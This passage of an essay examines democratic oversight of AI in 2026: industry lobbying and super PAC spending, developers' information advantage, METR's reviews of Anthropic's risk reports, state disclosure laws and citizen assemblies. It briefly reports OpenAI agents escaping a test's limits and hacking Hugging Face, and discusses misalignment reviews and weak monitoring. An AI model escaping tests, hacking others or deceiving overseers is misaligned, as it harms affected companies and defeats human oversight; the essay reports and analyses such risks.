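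| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These sums cover all the companies' lobbying, including Meta's work on children's safety online. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 (over $3.5 million) than in all of 2025 ($3.1 million), and OpenAI had its most expensive quarter so far. Anthropic's lobbying subjects included export controls and AI safety standards, and OpenAI's included copyright and infrastructure. The government still imposed export controls on Anthropic in June.

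Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation, argue that the growth in lobbying has stifled federal rules on AI. Congress had passed no major AI regulation by early 2026. Lobbying could explain this, but Congress also fails to pass most bills. Some of the largest AI companies also failed to get a law they wanted, which would have set federal rules that override state laws. Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to get such a provision through Congress in 2025. President Trump then issued an executive order to discourage state regulation, which is weaker than a statute because a later president can withdraw it.

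### The money in one New York primary

AI wealth can also enter politics through elections. Two networks of AI super PACs took part in the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with their campaigns.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. According to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), the group says it supports regulation but thinks Congress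 should take the lead.

Public First launched a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on the condition that the money not go to elections. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the independent researcher Molly White said that the conflict mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can sincerely favour regulation while expecting it to cost a competitor more.

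The networks' biggest fight was over Bores, a supporter of AI regulation who sought the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Most of the $21.3 million supported Bores, but he lost in June.

Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million opposing him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* page, which draws on Federal Election Commission filings. Estimates of spending in support of him vary with the date and the groups included. The highest, from Transformer as reported by the website AIChief, covers every super PAC that backed him.

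| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Who spent the money for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, early June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Three super PACs |
| Brown and colleagues, 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic |
| Sledge, October | $8.16 million (from Transformer) | About $13.1 million (the rest of the $21.3 million) | Public First's network |
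| Stan, November | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | Public First |
| AIChief, citing Transformer | $8.15 million | $19.4 million | All super PACs supporting Bores |

By the later counts, Bores's supporters spent between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much as Leading the Future spent against him. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, contributed $10 million in support of Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher, who was already the favourite. Adding that to the money against Bores makes the two sides roughly level.

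The result is also weak evidence about what voters think of AI rules, since Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had targeted, but Lasher, who won, had not promised to leave AI companies alone.

Defeating one candidate may still affect others. Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other legislators from trying to regulate AI, and Fortune quotes an observer who calls such spending partly a signal to other politicians. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded after the day's primaries that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were far from silenced. But candidates who had already made AI safety part of their campaign are the least likely to be deterred, and the effect would be greater on legislators who had not yet decided whether to take up the subject.

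### The general election

AI super PACs were much less active in close races after the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Over the whole cycle, they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports.

The competitive November race they spent the most on was the Senate election in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The state had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998.

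Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". A campaigner at Public Citizen told Sledge before the vote that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI that threatened their jobs. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that both industries deny having lost, and notes that their super PACs went undefeated in races that their candidates were always going to win.

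Public First has an interest in describing the result as a verdict on its rival. Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and a national swing towards one party would defeat many of the other party's candidates whatever their views on AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape some important races. That is plausible for South Carolina, where Andrews made this opposition part of her attack, but one cannot separate its effect from that of the other issues voters were considering.

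Local ballot measures indicate opinion more clearly, because voters decide a single question with no parties on the ballot. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 such measures, according to Stan. These votes probably took place where opposition was already strong, so they do not represent the whole country. Someone who votes against a data centre may also have no view on how the government should test AI models. Still, the votes gave people who live near a data centre a direct say, and a company's skill at drafting comments matters much less in this form of democratic oversight.

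### Why win rates mislead

Political groups often report how many of their candidates won. The best-documented example is Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry funds and that AI groups took as a model. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, about 92 percent.

By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 expected to be close. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. The overall win rate is high because each race counts once, whether the group spent $100,000 or $50 million on it.

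Any group can get a similar result without changing any outcome. If it gives small sums to 90 candidates who are certain to win, spends the rest of its money on ten toss-up races, and wins five of them, it can report a win rate of 95 percent.

Looking only at competitive races helps but doesn't solve the problem. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning towards one side, so the expected win rate need not be exactly half. With 18 races, Fairshake's underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 78 percent. Groups may also spend most on candidates who are in trouble, which would make the money look less effective than it was. A proper estimate would compare each result with what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe directly.

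Groups may also have good reasons to spend money on safe seats. White says that crypto groups do so partly to reward loyalty, and Fortune reports that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents. Besides campaigning against Bores, Think Big supported 16 other Democrats with between $288,000 and $1.43 million each. A member of Congress who would have won anyway may still be grateful, or may worry that the money will go to a challenger next time. Election results cannot show either effect. The evidence would have to come from the bills these members sponsor, their committee votes and the people they agree to meet, but there is almost no record of a legislator deciding not to propose an AI bill.

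## Whether public overseers can keep up with AI developers

Even if citizens had an equal say in the rules for AI, they might still be unable to tell whether developers follow them. Legislators, regulators and journalists have to find out what AI models can do and how companies use them, but the companies hold most of that information. Giving every voter the same chatbot would not remove this second inequality, between those who build AI and those who must oversee it.

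### What developers have that overseers lack

Developers use their best models before anyone else can. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's most capable model in mid-July was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic used this model only internally, so a regulator could not have bought access to it.

Developers also have records of how their models behave at work, and AI speeds up their staff's work. Anthropic has published more about this than most companies. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted. By September the share was above 90 percent, according to a securities filing that the news site Infobae reported in October. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes regular figures on how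 much AI research is done by AI, because outsiders cannot see this.

One outside estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, which examined Anthropic's internal data. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, summarises the findings in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), a letter to a British parliamentary committee, and says the company broadly agrees with them.

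| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 8 times | April to June 2026 |
| Code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | More than 45 times | July to September 2026 |
| Research staff's own estimate of their output, relative to working without AI | About 4 times | March 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude led | 26%, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 |
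| METR's estimate of how fast models improve on well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | October 2026 |

The measures differ so much that an overseer with only one of them could be badly misled. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and the jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is so large that the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. METR's estimate is the most relevant to oversight because it concerns the models rather than the volume of work. It is also the smallest number in the table, but a doubling in the speed of progress would still be hard for a legislature to keep up with. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

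The 26 percent figure also calls for caution, because an AI model supplied the main evidence on how much Anthropic relies on AI models, and nobody outside the company could repeat the measurement without the same records. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. "Led" means roughly that the AI did most of the work from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

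Outside overseers start with records of the agents' work that Anthropic itself reviews mostly by machine, so even people inside the company see little of what the agents do. According to the same report, Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and pass only about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to a human reviewer.

### AI and expertise in public bodies

Public bodies rarely publish comparable figures, so nobody can precisely calculate the gap between overseers and AI developers. In 1995, the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed about 140 people to explain technical questions to legislators. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has since built up a science and technology team. The European Commission's AI Office has reported a staff of more than 125, including lawyers and policy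 specialists as well as engineers.

Some federal agencies already use AI to analyse public comments, but Congress has been more cautious. The House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 and began offering them a version of it in late 2025. Journalists have adopted AI faster. In a Reuters Institute survey of about 1,000 British journalists in late 2024, 56 percent said they used AI for work at least weekly, most often for tasks like transcription and translation. This evidence is too old to describe 2026 well, and none of it measures whether AI made anyone better at investigating AI companies.

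AI tools could help public overseers keep up with developers. A legislator's assistant with no technical training can now ask a chatbot what a safety report leaves out, and a reporter can use one to search thousands of pages of court filings in an afternoon. If the levelling effect in the workplace trials carries over, a small office should gain more from these tools than a company full of specialists. But the tools can only help overseers analyze documents they already have, not test results that a developer has not disclosed. Overseers who rely on commercial models are also customers of the companies they oversee.

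Developers can also hire the government's advisers. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest. But few people understand frontier models, so governments that refuse to work with anyone who has industry ties may have few experts to choose from.

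### Dahl's argument against guardianship

One could argue that the few people who understand AI should make the decisions about it. The political scientist Robert Dahl examined this kind of argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He called the idea guardianship, meaning rule by a minority with superior knowledge and virtue, and traced it to Plato's *Republic*. Nuclear strategy was a hard case for supporters of democracy because it was technical, secret and potentially catastrophic. Dahl thought Americans had in practice already left it to a small group of officials and specialists.

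Dahl argued that guardians would need three things to deserve power: an understanding of what is good for people, a reliable desire to pursue it, and knowledge of how to achieve it. Technical training provides at most part of the third, since a physicist who understands warheads may know little about diplomacy. It gives no special authority on what is good for people, and many decisions that look technical also depend on how much risk to accept and who should bear it.

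More knowledge of computer science would not settle every disagreement about whether to release an AI model. Suppose all specialists agree that releasing a new model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, and that the model would save 200 lives through better medicine. The expected number of deaths is 100, so release saves more lives on average. Someone could accept all these figures and still oppose release because they think a society should not gamble with a disaster of that size.

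Dahl accepted that a public can delegate decisions to experts while keeping the final say, just as a patient can follow a doctor's advice and remain free to refuse it or see another doctor. But this works only if people understand enough to judge whether the experts are pursuing the goals they were given. When citizens lose that ability, delegation turns into guardianship, even though no one voted for it. This part of the argument poses the most difficulty for AI, because it makes democratic control depend on information that developers hold.

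### The case for expert control of AI

Supporters of expert control have a stronger case with AI than with most subjects. Democracy's usual advantage is that voters can replace a government and try something else, but a mistake with AI might be irreversible. The technology also changes between elections. Some of the evidence, such as instructions for making a pathogen, is too dangerous to publish, so the public cannot have an informed debate about it. And democracies already trust specialists to set interest rates and license medicines, mostly with good results.

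The reply is that legislatures delegate to central banks and medicines regulators. They set these bodies' goals and can change them, and outsiders can check the results. For example, anybody can compare inflation with the central bank's target. No comparable measure exists for the risk from an AI model, and the best-informed specialists tend to work for companies that profit from releasing it. Specialists also disagree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

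The speed and danger of AI development are still a strong reason to let specialists decide particular cases quickly, such as whether to delay a release. They don't justify letting specialists choose the level of acceptable risk or work without later review. Experts and the public may not be far apart on the general direction of regulation, since similar majorities of both told Pew that they worried more about too little regulation than too much.

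### Testing before release

Governments have set up their own institutes to test models, the best known being Britain's AI Security Institute. In a written answer of 3 December 2026, a minister said that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release, and described its relationships with developers as strong (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Those relationships matter because Britain has relied on voluntary commitments. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah then had to ask the minister, in her September letter, what reporting requirements existed for such incidents.

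Outside testers who get early access to a model may still be unable to determine the limits of its abilities. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's launch in June. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. As models improve, outside testers must keep writing harder tests or rely more on what the developer tells them.

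### What outside reviewers could confirm

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments, under terms of access that have changed from one review to the next. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It found the evidence in the report inadequate. With access to the documents, METR was able to find errors that Anthropic had missed: an internal staff survey had too small a sample, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

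The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic said, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm.

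METR could not confirm that the models were free of misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling it out. It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A citizen who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and could not have found this out without METR.

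By then Anthropic had offered better terms. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

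The deeper access led to sharper disagreement. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in an accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

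So when METR got better access, the public could check its conclusions less easily. Readers saw everything METR wrote in the lightweight October review, but in November they had to trust its judgement of evidence they could not see. That is reasonable if METR is competent and independent, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. But the company still chooses its evaluators and sets the terms. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted outside review, joining Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

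### A parliamentary committee asks for the evidence

A dispute in the House of Commons tested whether an elected body could see what METR had seen. The inquiry began in October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee then put their evidence to representatives of four developers. Former employees help overseers who have few technical staff, because they know which questions to ask.

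On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company refused on 4 December. It accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that it continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He granted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, but argued that the company could still show them to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy of the full report by 11 December.

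Bovens's definition of accountability fits the episode closely. The committee could ask questions and pass judgement, but it had no effective way to penalise refusal. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but they have little practical means of punishing a company that withholds them. Anthropic's concern about competitors is legitimate, but it applies much less to confidential disclosure, and Byrne seems to have the stronger case. A committee would still need people able to interpret what it received.

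### Three state laws

American states have begun to replace voluntary disclosure with legal duties. The trade publication The Paypers compared two of these laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster described a third in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
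| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, the state can punish them more easily for breaking their commitments than for making weak ones. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe the redactions and keep the full version.

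The legal definition of an incident determines what developers must report. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the developer must report only in narrower cases, for example when the model deceives the developer to evade its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that hacks another company might or might not qualify. Developers send the reports to California's emergency services office, which publishes only anonymised summaries, so officials learn more than voters do. Large developers must also summarise for the office the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally, so the law covers some unreleased models.

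Illinois comes closest to requiring reviews like METR's, but its audits start about a year and a half after the governor signed the law in July 2026. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, AI could complete tasks roughly 20 times as long by the time the audits start as it could when the law was signed. The trend may not hold, and companies need time to prepare. Still, detailed tests written into a law would probably be out of date before anyone applied them, which favours laws that require access and let auditors choose the tests.

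### Countries with few AI specialists

Britain and California can draw on institutes, universities and developers' offices. Most countries have far less to draw on, though their citizens use the same models. In a July 2026 report, a United Nations scientific panel warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Euronews' *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026). Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) adds that the panel found adoption growing unevenly and proposed a shared framework for responsible development.

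Many governments are also absent from major international discussions of AI governance. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that took part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance, or about three-fifths of the UN's members. The count leaves out the UN, where every member has a vote and the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in 2024. Signing a declaration also gives a country little power over AI companies based abroad.

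A government benefits most from a place in discussions about AI if it has someone qualified to send. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot test a frontier model, and a developer has little commercial reason to give it early access. The ministry could still use AI to study what California law requires companies to publish, so stronger disclosure rules in one place would help overseers everywhere. A shared body like the UN panel could also interpret the evidence for many countries. But it would have to get that evidence from the developers, and Anthropic has so far refused to give a committee of the British Parliament the full METR report.

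## Participatory governance as a counterweight

Open consultations favour people who have the time and skill to comment. One proposed remedy is to bring ordinary citizens into decisions about AI in settings designed to offset those advantages. Companies and universities have tried this several times since 2023, and researchers have tested AI tools that explain the subject, moderate the discussion or draft a common position.

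### What the theories imply for unequal skill

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. Arnstein had advised the US housing department and took her examples from federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods.

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Manipulation, 2 Therapy | Non-participation | Officials try to win people over or "cure" them |
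| 3 Informing, 4 Consultation, 5 Placation | Tokenism | Citizens hear, comment or advise, and officials decide |
| 6 Partnership, 7 Delegated power, 8 Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens negotiate with officials, outvote them or run the programme |

Her cases show how unequal expertise can undermine formal participation. In Providence, Rhode Island, black residents objected to a plan that put four small playgrounds in the white half of their neighbourhood and two in the black half. A city official replied with a long technical explanation of costs per square foot. Most of the residents did not understand it, and their representatives endorsed the plan.

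Residents of Philadelphia did better by refusing to endorse the city's 400-page funding application until they had time to review it. They then negotiated five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to delay plans until the two sides had settled their differences. They also won more than $20,000 a month for their organisation, which paid for planners and other technicians. Arnstein concluded that partnership works best when citizens are organised and can hire and fire their own technicians and lawyers. AI could now supply some of that expertise cheaply, but the residents won their seats by threatening to protest against the application.

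Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, objected that Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation treats more citizen power as always better, when an advisory role is sometimes more suitable. He proposed asking instead who takes part, how they communicate and make decisions, and what authority they have.

Most public forums are open to anyone, but wealthier and better educated people are more likely to come. At a typical hearing most people only listen, while negotiating or deliberating requires more knowledge and commitment. The skill people need also depends on their role. Fung cites John Dewey's remark that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches. A woman who lives beside a data centre can report smoke on her street without special training, but she would need much more help to negotiate the wording of an emissions limit.

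Deliberative democracy, a tradition that owes much to Jürgen Habermas and James Fishkin, holds that a decision is legitimate because of the reasoning that led to it. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, this requires that participants have relevant information and roughly equal chances to speak and be heard, that they aim at the common good, and that people can trace the outcome back to the discussion. Unequal skill is a serious problem for this theory, because a group may follow its most fluent speaker and believe it has followed the best argument.

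Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to approximate these conditions. A random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again.

### Who ends up in the room

A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who study an issue and make recommendations. An open meeting draws only people who choose to come, whereas the organisers of a mini-public also invite people who would never have come on their own, though those people can still decline.

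*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports on an assembly that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random in French-speaking Switzerland. Each person received a letter inviting them to answer an online survey and, if they wished, to volunteer for four days of discussion.

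| Stage | People | With a university-level education | On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 7,000 | – | – |
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Only 2.5 percent of the people invited volunteered, and the volunteers were better educated than the survey's respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers then drew 40 participants in a weighted lottery, which gave volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance. The lottery reduced the share of graduates to below its level in the survey and partly restored the share of people on the right.

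Weighting corrects only for traits that organisers measure. Suppose half the people at every level of education are confident speakers, and confident speakers are three times as likely to volunteer. Three-quarters of the volunteers at each level will then be confident speakers, so choosing the right number of graduates and non-graduates won't change that share. The Swiss organisers describe their participants as regular voters who are strongly engaged in civic life, and think the technical subject may have put off people who felt unfamiliar with AI.

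Differences in confidence and knowledge can also affect the discussion itself. In the earlier invented example, 50 percent of the high-skilled group and 70 percent of the low-skilled group supported a rule, and unequal influence lowered perceived support from 60 to 56.7 percent. A mini-public with equal numbers from each group would start at 60 percent support. But if one in five of the rule's low-skilled supporters gave way to more fluent opponents, support would fall to 53 percent, a larger distortion than unequal influence caused outside the mini-public.

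Good organisers try to prevent this. The Swiss assembly spent its first day learning about AI and getting acquainted in small groups, and the participants agreed on rules, including balanced speaking time. Such measures probably help, but a weekend is too short to teach someone the skills that another participant has gained from years of arguing professionally.

### Public input on AI so far

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes it as an effort by 1,000 people to draft a constitution, a list of principles for an AI model to follow. The participants, a sample meant to mirror the US adult population, voted on one another's proposals online and could add their own, but did not meet to discuss them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting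 constitution. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models.

Two years later, OpenAI ran a different kind of exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings. They did not comment on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

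The 80 percent figure probably overstates how well the document matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model could agree with people for reasons unrelated to the document.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and decided on them in an internal review. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

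Deliberative polls on AI have involved fewer people but more discussion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. The lab compared them with control groups, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from opinion changes that would have happened anyway.

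A month later, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents in a forum that Meta organised with the Stanford lab and companies including Microsoft, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. A Meta vice-president told FSI, a Stanford research institute, that such forums help companies develop products that respond to public opinion, a description that fits market research as well as it fits democracy.

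The Swiss assembly went furthest in letting citizens write their own conclusions. Its 40 members chose five issues and drafted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans, and support for people who have to change careers. They made access and education one of the five issues, even though equitable access had received only 5.2 percent of respondents' choices for Switzerland's priorities in AI policy in the survey before the assembly, compared with 36.4 percent for privacy and personal data.

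The table places each exercise on Arnstein's ladder. Gathering opinions counts as consultation, and letting citizens draft advice that others may ignore counts as placation.

| Exercise | Participants | Selection | Who kept the final decision | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 | Sample meant to mirror US adults | Anthropic | Placation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 | Recruited in 19 countries, English readers only | OpenAI | Consultation |
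| Stanford poll, October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | Participants compared with control groups | Legislators | Consultation |
| Meta forum, November 2025 | 503 | Representative sample in two countries | Each company | Consultation |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | Random invitations, then a weighted lottery | Swiss authorities and others | Placation |

None of them reached partnership. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, judge AI practice in general more harshly, placing it at informing or consultation at best. On the four-tier ladder they propose for AI, the company exercises would fall on the second tier, where private organisations take in limited feedback and keep control of how their models behave.

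### AI tools in the discussion

AI tools might reduce the inequality that selection by lot leaves behind. Researchers tried one such tool, VoicesView, with 72 residents of Seattle and Ann Arbor. It retrieves ten comments from recordings of city council meetings and summarises them, linking each claim to the comment that supports it. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* compares the residents' answers before using the tool with their answers to a second survey, which they received two days later. They typically spent about seven minutes actively using the tool.

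| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knew their city's rule on public comments | 53% | 74% |
| Felt that local government hears their own voice | 28% | 46% |
| Thought commenters advocate for issues they care about | 49% | 62% |
| Thought commenters can influence the council | 49% | 51% |

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from answering the same questions twice. The second row raises a harder problem because many more residents felt heard, even though they had no more influence over the council than before. Feeling heard could encourage people to speak up, but it could also leave them content with a process that ignores them, which was Arnstein's complaint about token participation.

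The Habermas Machine, an AI model that researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024, drafts statements that a divided group can accept. In their experiments in Britain, members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The model drafted several group statements and predicted which one the members would like best. Members criticised that draft, and the model revised it. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* notes that the model's statements drew broader agreement than those of human mediators. Participants preferred the model's version 56 percent of the time.

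The margin is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The method could still make participants' influence more equal, because the model puts everyone's view into equally fluent prose and nobody can dominate by talking. But people who write clearer opinions and sharper criticisms might have more influence on the statement, and comparing average preferences would not reveal this.

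*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, that tested a moderator built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing in writing whether health care should use AI. At three points, the bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments and introduced one that was missing. In the first experiment, groups mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it. In the second, the averages were between 16.2 and 17.4 with the bot, depending on how the researchers labelled it, and 15.4 without it. Telling people that the moderator was an AI made no significant difference.

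The researchers reported no effect on how evenly members contributed, but their measure could hardly have detected one. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average and compared these ratios between groups with and without the bot. The ratios average 1 in every group, whether four people write four comments each or one person writes thirteen and the others write one each.

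Participants' own accounts are more informative. In the second experiment, people in groups with the bot felt they had less opportunity to take part, and three of the bot's four versions made the discussion seem less representative. Vuk and colleagues also cite earlier work in which conversational agents increased women's participation in online debates. Software can therefore probably change who speaks, but adding arguments seems to be the wrong way to do it.

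### A new deliberative divide

These tools help only people who are willing to join. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans, a sample designed to represent the adult population, about forums in which either people or AI did jobs such as summarising arguments, checking facts or choosing topics. Each person read descriptions of six of the twelve jobs, with three of the six randomly assigned to AI, and said after each how interested they would be in taking part.

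Interest was 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) lower when AI did the job, and expected quality was about 0.22 standard deviations lower. This "AI penalty" was small on average but varied widely with people's views of AI. By the study's estimates, it was about 0.47 points for people one standard deviation more worried than average about AI's risks, and about 0.13 points for those one standard deviation less worried. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no penalty.

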